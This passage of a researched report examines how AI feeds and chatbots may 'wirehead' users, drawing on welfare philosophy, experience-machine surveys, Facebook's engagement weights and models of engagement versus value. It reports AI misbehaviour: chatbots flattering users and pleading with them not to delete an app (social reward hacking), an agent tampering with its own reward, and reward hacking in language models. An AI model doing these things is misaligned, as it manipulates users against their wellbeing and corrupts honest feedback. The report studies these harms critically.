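- In reward function tampering, it changes what it finds rewarding. Here Gao's example is meditation.
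- In wireheading proper, it tampers with the reward signal itself. One of Gao's examples is a drug that imitates dopamine.

Under Gao's definitions, no feed or chatbot wireheads anyone, because they reach the brain only through the eyes and ears. Undeserved praise is closer to input tampering, since the user hears what she would hear if her work were good. A feed that slowly gives her a taste for outrage is closer to changing her reward function, which is a preference shift. These distinctions help prevent us from treating a feed as if it were an electrode, but they put products that leave users with the same complaint into different categories.

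*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) defines "social reward hacking" as an AI using social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions to gain short-term reward, in a way that harms the user's long-term psychological well-being. The reward could include longer conversations, more personal information or better ratings. The AI is hacking its own reward, and it does so by influencing the user.

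Their examples include flattery and emotional tactics that keep people from leaving. They report that chatbots from the companion app Replika have urged users not to delete the app. Flattery normally raises the user's reward responses, but a plea to stay may not, because someone can stay out of guilt and feel worse. Such a plea would be social reward hacking without being human wireheading. Clip B could be the reverse, because a countdown of shocking moments doesn't need social cues.

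Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it. An effect that builds up over months of friendly conversation is harder to recognise and guard against than an attack from outside. A definition of human wireheading shouldn't require intent, because that would exclude many of the cases people are concerned about.

### A working definition

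For present purposes, an AI product wireheads a user if it meets three conditions:

1. It raises the user's wanting or liking.
2. The good that this response normally indicates does not come with it, in the user's own considered judgment.
3. The product does this because a person or a training process selected it for the response, or for the engagement and approval that the response produces.

The last condition excludes accidents. Any large library of videos contains some that are exciting and worthless, and a user who finds one by chance has not been wireheaded. The condition is met if the software showed her the video because people like her couldn't stop watching it.

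This definition is looser than Gao's and about as loose as Armstrong's. It doesn't require the product to bypass the senses, so applying the term "wireheading" to an app doesn't show that the app acts on the brain like an electrode or a drug. The table applies the definition to six cases.

| Case | Whose reward rises? | Does the usual good come with it? | Human wireheading? | Ordinary misalignment? |
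|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent edits its own reward register | The agent's | No | No; the agent wireheads itself | Yes |
| A slot machine | The gambler's | Rarely | Similar, but usually without AI | No |
| A flattering answer from a chatbot | The user's | Not if the praise is undeserved | Yes, if training favoured praise because users liked it | Yes, if the developer wanted honest answers |
| A feed the user regrets | Probably the user's | Not in her own judgment | Yes, if the regret survives reflection and the feed selected for the response | Not if the developer wanted watch time |
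| A false news story | Depends on the story | No | Only if it pleases or excites her and the software selected it for that | Depends on what the developer wanted |
| A loved hobby | The user's | Yes | No | No |

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of ideal learning agents, contains a simple version of the agent in the first row, with no human brain involved. The agent moves around a grid where one tile lets it alter its own sensors. Once it does, every reward it reads is the largest number the program can safely handle, about 10 quadrillion.

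A slot machine makes gamblers want to keep playing and, on average, takes their money. The maker intends this, so the machine isn't misaligned in the ordinary sense. An ordinary machine with fixed odds also learns nothing about the player. If a casino used software that learned which games and offers kept each customer playing, that would be human wireheading for the customers who wished they had stopped. A customer who sets aside £20 for the evening and thinks it well spent hasn't been wireheaded.

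Whether a chatbot's praise is flattery depends on facts outside the conversation, so nobody can tell from its answer alone. "This is an excellent business plan" is useful feedback if the plan is excellent, but it only imitates useful feedback if the plan is hopeless. The user may enjoy hearing it equally in both cases, which is why her considered judgment has to include the relevant facts.

Regret is an imperfect sign of wireheading. Someone brought up to think that watching television is lazy might feel guilty about an evening of films that she would defend if she thought about it. Someone else might never regret her hours on a feed because she has never added them up. This is why the criterion in the table is whether the regret survives reflection, but researchers usually have only a rating or a survey answer to go on.

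Deceiving people and wireheading them are different wrongs. A false report of poison in the water supply leaves a reader frightened and misinformed, but it need not trigger any reward response. A false report that her party has won the election is much closer to flattery, because it gives her the joy of a victory that didn't happen. In either case, the software that shows her the story may be selecting only for clicks.

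The hobby case keeps the definition from covering everything people do a lot. A woman who plays chess on an app for three hours a day and is glad of it isn't wireheaded, however strongly she wants the next game, and even if her family thinks chess is a waste of time. This makes the user the authority on what is good for her, which she wouldn't be under some theories of well-being.

### Is this only outer misalignment?

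AI researchers use the term "outer misalignment" for cases where the objective developers give a system fails to capture what they, or people in general, want. Many would classify human wireheading as outer misalignment and see no need for a separate term. An introductory article by AISafety.info applies the label both to an AI that seizes control of its own reward and to the hypothetical AI told to make people happy, though it notes that some pure hedonists would deny that the second case lacks anything of value. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (2024) classifies the same thought experiment as reward hacking.

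*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further, and treats hours of scrolling as a repeat of the rat experiments "with smartphones instead of electrodes". The comparison is much too strong. The paper's explanation is that we fall back on proxies because we can't specify human values mathematically. This is sound but limited, because it assumes the developer was trying to specify what is good for users, whereas the developer in the two-clip example wanted minutes of use and specified that.

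In their chapter on value alignment in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Keeling argue that alignment involves the AI system, the user, the developer and society. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these four at the expense of another, and favouring the developer over the user is one of the six varieties they list. They cite technologies that optimise for engagement at the expense of well-being as an existing example of misalignment. Similarly, *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022) describes the task as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, designers and society. On this view, the repaired app that shows clip B is misaligned. It seemed aligned only because we treated the developer as the principal, the party whose goals the system ought to serve.

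This is largely right, and the disagreement is partly about words. If "misalignment" includes failing the user, then human wireheading is one kind of misalignment. Armstrong, too, holds that all wireheading is a failure of value alignment. But there are other kinds of misalignment. A product can also favour its developer by selling the user's data or making it hard to move to a competitor, and neither involves the user's reward responses.

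Making the user the principal does not solve the problem either. Suppose a charity takes over the video app. It runs no adverts, wants only what is good for its users, and trains the software on the ratings they give as soon as each clip ends. If the excitement of the countdown pushes those ratings up and wears off overnight, the software will still show clip B. This is clearly outer misalignment, and it happens because the charity's measure of the user's good depends on the same response that the clip sets off.

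In the charity's app, the user has become part of the AI's measuring system. Africa and Ting distinguish exploiting a poor measure from interfering with the measuring process, but a chatbot that flatters the people who rate it is arguably doing both. A commenter on Armstrong's post prefers the term "reward tampering", and lists the preferences of a user who gives feedback as one of the things an agent might tamper with. When users' approval is the reward, the same act can wirehead both the agent and the user.

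### Losing control without misalignment

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people can lose control over their lives to AI systems that are perfectly aligned with what they intend, because the systems can influence the intentions themselves. This can happen without the AI deceiving anyone or trying to gain power.

Mitelut and colleagues support this with simulations. A simulated person chooses repeatedly among four options that are equally good on average, while random events raise or lower the value she places on each. After 10,000 steps, she is still choosing all four about equally often. They then add an AI that recommends whichever option it rates highest, and each recommendation makes that option slightly more valuable to her. This increase is only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but she ends up choosing one option almost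 exclusively.

Such a small nudge can matter because random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of size 1, a value has typically moved by about 100. A nudge of 0.005 that always goes the same way adds up to 50 over the same period. It also helps keep the favoured option in front, which attracts further nudges. In another version, where the AI knew only the person's original values, the narrowing still happened, but more slowly.

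The simulated person collected more reward with the AI than without it. Mitelut and colleagues write that the "wireheading" happens in the user rather than in the AI, meaning that the user's preferences change. In this report, that counts as a preference shift, which can happen with or without wireheading. For example, a user's tastes might narrow, without wireheading, to one kind of music that she really loves.

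The simulation shows that the effect is possible under its assumptions, most importantly that every recommendation makes the recommended option more valuable to the person. Real recommendations can also bore people or introduce them to something new, and the simulation involved no real users. Still, the argument raises a difficulty for the working definition, which relies on the user's considered judgment, because a product that has changed her tastes may have changed that judgment too.

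### Who notices, which tests find it, and who must act

Whether we call clip B misalignment or wireheading matters because the two show up differently and have different remedies. Developers have good reason to notice ordinary misalignment. When the timer was broken, the app recorded 30 minutes of viewing but showed only two adverts, and an accountant would eventually have noticed the mismatch. After the repair, viewing rises from 10 minutes to 25 and adverts from two to five, so everyone at the company sees an improvement.

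The user is only slightly better placed to notice. She knows how her own evening went but not how other users' evenings went, and people often misjudge why they keep returning to something. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that users can't see a developer's training data, evaluations or monitoring. They therefore can't check whether a system is working in their interest.

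Companies sometimes discover that they have trained a product to please its users too much. A press account quoted in the blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered people too much. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's staff concluded that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges that users liked. By then the flattery had become an embarrassment, so the company probably had as strong an interest in fixing it as its users did, which is unusual.

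The two problems also need different tests. Checking the software against its specification would expose the broken timer, and the repaired app would pass. A trial comparing the two clips on watch time would favor B. The developer would have to ask users about B the next day, after the excitement had worn off, to find anything wrong with it. Testers checking for flattery need questions with known answers so they can tell when praise is undeserved. If a product has changed what its users want, even the next day's rating could be misleading. Researchers would then need a record of what the users wanted beforehand, or a comparison with similar people who had never used the product.

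An engineer can fix a timer without asking permission, but replacing B with A means giving up three adverts out of five, which only someone with authority over the objective can decide to do. Korinek and Balwit similarly argue that failures of direct alignment call mainly for better technical work, whereas failures of social alignment usually reflect a conflict of interests and need laws, norms or other outside pressure. Gabriel and Keeling add that a system that favours its user over its developer may be a commercial failure without being an ethical one.

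Lange would place the responsibility on the developer, who he thinks owes a duty to each user. He compares developers to fiduciaries, such as trustees, who control something important to another person and must act in that person's interest. Fiduciaries owe loyalty, care, good faith and candour. He argues that a developer takes on these duties by building an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it over a long period. If one company trains the system and another runs it, each is responsible for the decisions it controls.

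In Lange's account, a developer can breach these duties even if no user comes to harm, so a company that tuned a companion chatbot to keep people talking could be at fault without proof that the conversations made them worse off. That would be a considerable advantage, because the harm done by something like clip B is so hard to demonstrate. But legal scholars dispute whether online companies should count as fiduciaries at all. The argument is also weaker for a video app than for a chatbot, because a list of clips isn't presented as being on the user's side.

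## Whether a satisfied user can have been wronged

Suppose Martin talks to a companion chatbot for four hours every evening. He enjoys it, and says so in a survey the next morning. Since he started, he has dropped out of a pub quiz team he had belonged to for years. Anyone who thinks the chatbot has wireheaded Martin needs a standard by which he is worse off despite his satisfaction. The working definition relies on his considered judgment, but rival standards lead to different conclusions about him.

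### Four standards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the term for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good as a means to something else. Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984) divides theories of well-being into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. For judging products, it helps to split the desire theories in two, because what Martin picks at eleven at night may not be what he would pick after thinking about it.

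A hedonist can agree that friends and achievements matter, but holds that they matter only because of how they make us feel. The view is attractive partly because it is hard to explain how something that never affects Martin's experience, even indirectly, could make his life worse for him. For a hedonist, if his enjoyment is real, the chatbot has served him well, and the products that fail are those that increase wanting without increasing liking. But a hedonist needn't take Martin's word as final, because the pleasure in his whole life is what counts. Four pleasant hours could still be a loss if the quiz was more fun, or if he will be lonely when the company shuts the app down.

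Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. They rely on choices because people often say they want things they don't act on. Martin may tell a survey that he wishes he read more, but he spends four hours a night with the chatbot, and nobody knows his alternatives better than he does. By this standard, the chatbot serves him well. The same would be true if he hated every minute and kept coming back, so the standard can't detect wireheading. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, add that choices depend on the options available. If the quiz team had disbanded, Martin's evenings would tell us little about whether he preferred the chatbot to the quiz.

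Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you with a strong desire for another dose every morning, and supposed that you had a free supply for life. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, the drug makes yours much better, which he thought was plainly false. One fix is to count only desires about how your life goes as a whole. The drug then doesn't count as an improvement for most people, because they would rather not be addicted, even with a reliable supply.

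Considered judgment extends that repair to what Martin would think if he knew the relevant facts, including how his hours add up and how the company trained the chatbot to talk to him. This standard allows him to be wrong about an evening without making anyone else the authority on his life. It doesn't automatically decide the case, because he might approve of the whole arrangement if he finds being with people exhausting. Its weakness is that nobody can interview the fully informed Martin, and whoever guesses what he would say may attribute their own opinion to him.

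On an objective list theory, friendship and knowledge are good for Martin even if he would rather do without them. The philosopher Shelly Kagan described a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they were all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people feel that he had a worse life than a man with the same experiences whose family did love him. An objective list theory explains why, and it implies that Martin has lost something if a chatbot has replaced his friends, even if he approves on full reflection. The theory doesn't specify how much pleasure would make up for a lost friend, and someone has to decide what belongs on the list.

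All of these standards except revealed preference would condemn the countdown of shocking moments, which its viewer barely enjoyed and regretted the next day, but they give different answers about people like Martin.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is the best-known test of whether feeling good is enough for a good life. The machine stimulates your brain so that you feel as if you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. Once inside, you don't know you are in it. In Nozick's 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints, you choose whether to plug in for the rest of your life, and everyone else has the same offer, so nobody needs you to stay out.

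If only feelings matter, you should plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate any life you wanted. Most people say they wouldn't, and many philosophers concluded that contact with reality must be good for us in itself, because that best explains why people refuse. If they are right, the same intuition counts against wireheading people, even those who enjoy it.

Later researchers looked for other explanations. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented Nozick's story to 79 students, and 66 chose reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the story rules out, such as the machine breaking down. Some mentioned responsibilities to other people, which are a good reason to stay out but not a reason to think that life inside would be bad for the person living it.

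Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by telling students that they were already in a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Weijers then tried to remove the influence of familiarity by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half outside, and had enjoyed himself much more inside. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) kept Boris but made his two possible futures equally happy. In unpublished results described in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked people about themselves again and told some of them that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

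| Version of the story | Chose real life |
|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, students | 84% |
| Already inside, real life unknown | 54% |
| Already inside, real life is a prison | 13% |
| Already inside, real life is wealth in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 90% |
| A new version of Nozick's offer, online sample | 58% |
| The same, with family and friends already in machines | 32% |

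Half the students whom De Brigard offered a rich life in Monaco preferred to stay in the machine, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, though where they start shouldn't matter if people care mainly about reality. He attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 13% as the result of the reversal without mentioning the prison, which makes the evidence against Nozick look much stronger than it is. De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so the true figure for Monaco could easily be 30% or 70%. Rowland also points out that the reversed story has its own status quo, the machine.

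The philosopher Basil Smith raised a different objection, that anyone who leaves the machine loses everyone they know. The 2018 results support him. In the last version in the table, people could not reach their real family and friends whichever option they chose, but the machine offered convincing copies, and only about a third still chose reality. Some of the apparent attachment to reality was probably attachment to particular people. However, the results are sensitive to wording and sample, which both changed between the 2013 and 2018 versions of the basic offer and moved the result by 26 points, as much as the loss of everyone's family did.

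Rowland argues that people can value reality and still choose the machine for Boris, because they give more weight to pleasure. When both lives were equally pleasant, 73 of his 81 participants chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this survey because it didn't let anyone answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is that even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose the real life, because it is just as pleasant and has a 5% chance of being better. So the 90% who chose reality show that few people are certain of hedonism, which is much weaker evidence that hedonism is false.

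Hindriks and Douven found in 2018 that 29% of people would accept the machine, while 53% would accept a pill that makes them feel wonderful but leaves them in the real world. A comedy feed is more like the pill, since it changes Martin's mood without misleading him about his life. A chatbot that convinces him his dreadful poems are brilliant is more like the machine, or like the businessman's family. If people's reactions are a guide, flattery does him more harm than the feed, even when both please him equally.

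Weijers concluded that his less biased story gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. The story should not carry much more weight in judging apps, because they differ from the machine. Martin knows that he is talking to software, and nobody has guaranteed him a happy life in return. *Re-Examining Nozick’s Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* criticises companion apps for offering instant gratification in place of ways of dealing with hardship that bring more lasting fulfilment, a criticism that a hedonist could accept. By contrast, De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, cites virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning. Judging by the surveys, Martin's loss of his quiz team is more worrying than the unreality of what replaced it.

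### When the product has changed the judge

Suppose Martin now spends his evenings talking to an AI, which would have appalled him two years ago. Since then, thousands of agreeable conversations with it have left him thinking that human company is overrated. He has all the facts, has thought it over, and approves of how he spends his evenings.

If we go by the earlier Martin's preferences, we have to reject any change he would not have wanted in advance, including some that people are later very glad of. But a product could justify anything by changing its users thoroughly enough if we went by the present Martin's preferences instead. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that makes a happy person abandon their career, their goals and the people they love, but leaves them more satisfied over their lifetime. The post argues that taking the pill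 could be worse for someone who would rather keep what they love now. Many people would agree, and if they are right, lifetime satisfaction is not the only thing that is good for a person.

Ashton and Franklin propose asking users about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys a film but wishes he didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who is glad to enjoy it has what they call a "righteous-pleasure". People also have preferences about what they will like in future. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that changed his taste would benefit him. People also care how their preferences change. Martin might welcome a taste for solitude that he acquired by reading philosophy, but resent the same taste if an app had trained it into him.

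A system that respected these preferences would predict how a recommendation was likely to change a user and get the user's permission before making it. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it. They also suggest that a recommender could show users the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred from someone's viewing that he loves 1970s musicals, he can say that this isn't really him, and the system can treat that viewing as an anomaly.

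On their account, an outside party manipulates someone by deliberately changing that person's preferences without permission, even if the person knows what is happening. This definition can explain how a company has wronged Martin even if he is no worse off. If it set out to give him a taste for its product without asking, it made a decision that was his to make. Lange's fiduciary duties lead to a similar conclusion, because a developer can breach them without harming anyone. But if the change was an unplanned result of training, it may not count as deliberate, even though the effect on him is the same.

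Ashton and Franklin argue for the proposal but report no trial of it. The system would have to predict how a recommendation will change what a person values, which is much harder than predicting a click. Any one conversation also probably affects Martin too little to justify asking him about it, and he would soon stop reading the questions. Instead of asking users, formal models of changing preferences compare them with how they would have developed without the system, but Ashton and Franklin object that such methods can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

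The more basic difficulty is that a recommender could change the meta-preferences too, as they admit. They answer, in part, that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing his wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change even that. Nobody knows whether two years of nightly conversation is more like the restaurant or the illness. A company could at least ask Martin on the first day which changes in himself he would object to, and ask again later. Different answers would be a reason to investigate, though they wouldn't prove manipulation.

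### The charge of paternalism

Martin is an adult who has found something he enjoys. Telling him that he has been wronged looks like paternalism, overriding a person's choices for his own good. The critics may just dislike the way he lives, as the chess player's family disliked chess.

The charge is most serious for objective list theories, which allow that others can know what is good for Martin even when he disagrees after careful thought. It is less serious for considered judgment, which appeals to values he already holds. Its seriousness also depends on whether the critics want to restrain Martin or the company. A rule against training a companion to plead with users who try to leave would take nothing from him that he is likely to miss, unlike a four-hour limit on his conversations.

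Defenders of such rules can add that, even without regulation, the company influences users such as Martin through its decisions about how the chatbot talks and what to train it for. That is true, but it is no reason to think that a regulator would influence them better.

A stronger reply is that people sometimes ask for limits themselves. The woman in the 1986 case report on thalamic stimulation wore a sore into the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. If they had refused to return it, they would have been holding her to her own request. But she also made the demand to have it back, so her family would need a reason to treat the first request as the considered one. The damage the device was doing to her life is a fairly good reason.

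A single patient with an electrode is poor evidence about phone users. Experiments on self-control among social media users are better evidence of how many want help using a product less. Even if many do, that would not settle what to do about Martin, who hasn't asked for help. If he still approves of his use after learning the facts, and the product did not create that approval, then he has not been wireheaded by the considered-judgment standard. Voluntary limits suit this position well because they help people who regret their use without restricting those who don't.

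### Costs that fall on other people

Other people may lose something even when a user doesn't. Martin's quiz team is a player short, and if he had young children, some of his four hours would be time he could have spent with them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hedonistic utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible for everyone, would usually refuse the experience machine because she could do more good for others outside it.

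Turchin and a co-author extend this to whole societies in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argue that new drugs, brain implants and software will make intense pleasure cheap and easy to get, and that people who have it may stop working, having children and looking after their health. They expect AI to contribute by finding out what each person responds to most. They think wireheading alone is very unlikely to cause human extinction, but that it could contribute to a slow collapse. Mass unemployment would increase demand for wireheading, since people living on a basic income would have a lot of free time.

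The argument depends heavily on the claim that wireheading is "not self-limiting", so that a user keeps seeking more until something breaks down. Some animal evidence supports this. In a 1976 experiment that Turchin describes, monkeys could inject themselves with stimulants for 23 hours a day, and most of those with access to cocaine or amphetamines died within five days. But three of the five monkeys given access to another stimulant, diethylpropion, survived the whole month, and one animal in the experiment was eating normally again by the thirteenth day. Olds's rats also seemed to become sated at some electrode sites but not at others. Whether the process limits itself seems to depend on the drug or the part of the brain stimulated.

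More things restrain people. Turchin also says that most people never try hard drugs, even when they are available, and that most prefer a variety of pleasures to pressing a single button. Societies have had time to ban the worst drugs and build customs around milder ones. In the same article, Turchin writes that millions play computer games and only a few are harmed, and judges that games in their current form cannot be catastrophic. So "not self-limiting" is false as a general claim.

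Turchin thinks the most dangerous product would be easy to use and pleasant at first, with harms that emerge so slowly that it becomes widespread before anyone recognises them. Software could fit this description better than heroin does. A feed that learns can also offer its user something else when he tires of it, which a drug can't do, and this weakens one of the natural limits on use. This explains how the harm could spread, but to show that it is happening, researchers would have to find that heavy users work less or neglect their families because of the product. Turchin offers no such measurements for feeds or chatbots.

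## Why engagement metrics come apart from what users value

A ranker, the program that orders the posts in a feed, is trained on what people do, with hardly any data on whether they were glad they did it. The size of the gap between engagement and what users value depends on what the company measures and how hard it optimises for that measure.

### How a ranker builds a feed

The major platforms build their feeds in much the same way, according to Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough program narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how likely she is to like, comment on, share or keep watching each one, based on how similar users responded to similar posts. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that engineers have chosen, adds up the results and sorts the candidates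 by their totals. It makes a few adjustments, such as spacing out posts by the same person, before showing her the list. The app logs how she responds and uses the logs to train later predictions.

The score of a post for a given user is:

score = c × Σ *w*ₐ P(*a*)

P(*a*) is the predicted probability that she takes action *a*, *w*ₐ is the weight of that action, and Σ means the sum over all the actions. Facebook's version also has c, which is larger when she is close to the person who posted.

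This design is still in use. xAI's *x-algorithm*, the 2026 code for the For You feed on X, ranks posts from accounts the user follows alongside posts from other accounts. A model based on xAI's Grok predicts how the user will respond to each post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions.

Such a system can learn that quarrels hold people's attention without anyone programming that in. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay stresses that rankers contain very little psychology and mostly look for patterns in behaviour. Their predictions are also limited, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. Engineers also prefer plentiful signals, which tend to be the ones that take users the least thought to give. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views instead of survey answers or thumbs-up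 clicks because they had vastly more data on completed views.

### Facebook's weights

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and sharing less. The following January, Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed would favour posts that led to conversations and "meaningful interactions". Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents that show how the company measured "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The points in this table come from a December 2017 note that Metz describes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The probabilities are invented for a hypothetical user, Ruth, who might see a friend's wedding photo or an article about race that another friend has shared.

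| Action | Points | Chance with the photo | Chance with the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no text added | 5 | 5% | 4% |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | 0% | 0% |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 1% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **0.75** | **1.14** |

Ruth is five times as likely to like the photo, but the article ranks first because she is slightly more likely to comment on it. A comment with at least about five different words could count as significant. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people interacting only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) gives the same points for likes, emojis and comments but different ones for event replies.

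Facebook chose the weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post as a result. So the weights partly reflected what keeps people posting, rather than what their friends gain from reading the posts.

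Mark Zuckerberg had told users to expect to spend less time on Facebook, but to find that time better spent. According to Hagey and Horwitz, time spent did fall, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. (According to a later internal note that Metz describes, the change increased the time people spent looking at the News Feed.) But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed its users that summer, many thought their feeds had got worse. The head of BuzzFeed complained that one of the site's big successes was a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. A political party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

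BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and political parties have an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness. Reason also disputes the popular claim that Facebook rewarded anger. The "love" emoji was also worth more than a like, and people clicked it 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry". This is a good answer to complaints about emojis, but a weaker one to complaints about comments, which earned six times as many points and aren't labelled as loving or angry.

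Facebook later cut the weight of reshares to 1.5 but kept the weight of comments high. In 2020, staff proposed to stop boosting posts that long chains of strangers were likely to reshare. One of them recorded Zuckerberg's answer: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In a clear example of Goodhart's law, the company had introduced MSI in the name of users' well-being, but two years later it treated a fall in MSI as grounds for rejecting a change meant to help them.

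### Value plus pull

A simple model shows how much users can lose when a feed ranks by engagement. Suppose that the engagement a post gets from a user, E, is the sum of its value to her, V, and everything else that makes her respond, X:

E = V + X

X is the post's pull. It could come from a teasing title or a row in the comments. All three quantities are measured from the average, so an average post has a V and an X of zero. If V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then:

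expected V = E × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

Here var is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of V from E, which is the covariance of V and E divided by the variance of E. Since X is independent of V, the covariance is var(V) and the variance of E is var(V) + var(X). If V and X are normally distributed, the line gives the exact average of V for each value of E.

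Let V have a variance of 1 and X a variance of 4, so that pull varies more than value. The fraction is then 1/5, and a post with an engagement of 5 has an expected value of 1. The most engaging of 500 candidates is typically about 3 standard deviations above the average, which here means an engagement of 6.8 and an expected value of 1.4. Ranking by V directly would typically select a post with a value of about 3.0. A random post has an average value of 0, so ranking by engagement still helps the user, but it gives her less than half the value she could have gotten from the same 500 posts.

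In this version, optimising harder by searching more candidates always improves the ranker's top choice, though that choice's pull grows four times as fast as its value.

The result changes if X has heavier tails than V, meaning that extreme pull is much more common than extreme value. Suppose one post in a thousand has a pull of 10 and the others have none. A post that scores 3 is then almost certainly worth 3, while a post that scores 10 is almost certainly an average post with a pull of 10. About 39% of the time, a set of 500 candidates includes at least one post with a pull of 10, which ranks first, ahead of a much better post.

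In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result about selecting items by a metric that equals their true value V plus an error X. If the tail of X is heavy enough compared with that of V, the expected V of the selected items falls back to its average without selection as the threshold rises. If X has light tails and V has no upper limit, the expected V instead grows without bound.

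The theorem was written with language models in mind, and when Kwa and colleagues examined two of the reward models used to train them, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. There is a hint that feeds are heavy-tailed instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a finding that the most viewed video on a TikTok account has, on average, 64 times as many views as the account's median video. But people share popular videos with each other, which can produce huge differences in views between videos of similar appeal. A score like Facebook's also has a ceiling, because no probability exceeds 1, so the theorem's limit can't literally apply to it, though something like the 39% example still could.

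The assumption that V and X are independent also matters, and Kwa and colleagues think it probably fails in practice. If the posts with the most pull tend to be the least worthwhile, ranking by engagement can be worse than choosing at random. With the same variances and a covariance of −1.5 between V and X, the fraction becomes (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3), or −0.25, and a post that scores 4 has an expected value of −1. V and X could also be positively correlated, as they presumably are for jokes.

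### One user with two selves

The sum counts every post separately, but people who regret their use often complain that they couldn't stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares them to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that she loves chips and refills the bowl, though she may have been hoping he would take it away.

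Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self is still interested. Until she loses interest, posts are worth *v* each on average, and afterwards they are worth nothing. Every post also uses up time that she could have spent on something worth W. Meanwhile, each post has a probability *p* of catching the impulsive self, and when it does, she goes on to the next post whether or not she wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. On average:

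posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − W)/(1 − *q*) − *p*W/(1 − *p*)

The terms with *q* cover the posts she sees while she is interested, and the terms with *p* cover those she sees after she has had enough. If the net benefit of a visit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. With *v* at 2, W at 1 and *q* at 0.9, raising the moreishness has these effects:

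| Moreishness, *p* | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that tested these versions in order would see engagement nearly double, then fall to zero when the user goes "cold turkey". The company could also have lengthened her visits by making the content interesting for longer. With *q* at 0.95 and no moreishness, she views 20 posts and gains 20. With *q* back at 0.9 and *p* at about 0.91, she also views 20 posts but gains nothing.

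Moreishness can be good for her. If posts get better as they get more moreish, so that *v* is 2 + *p*, she gains most when *p* is about 0.68. She then views 12 posts and gains almost 15, compared with a gain of 10 when *p* was zero. A company that maximises engagement would raise *p* further, to about 0.95, where she views about 30 posts and gains nothing.

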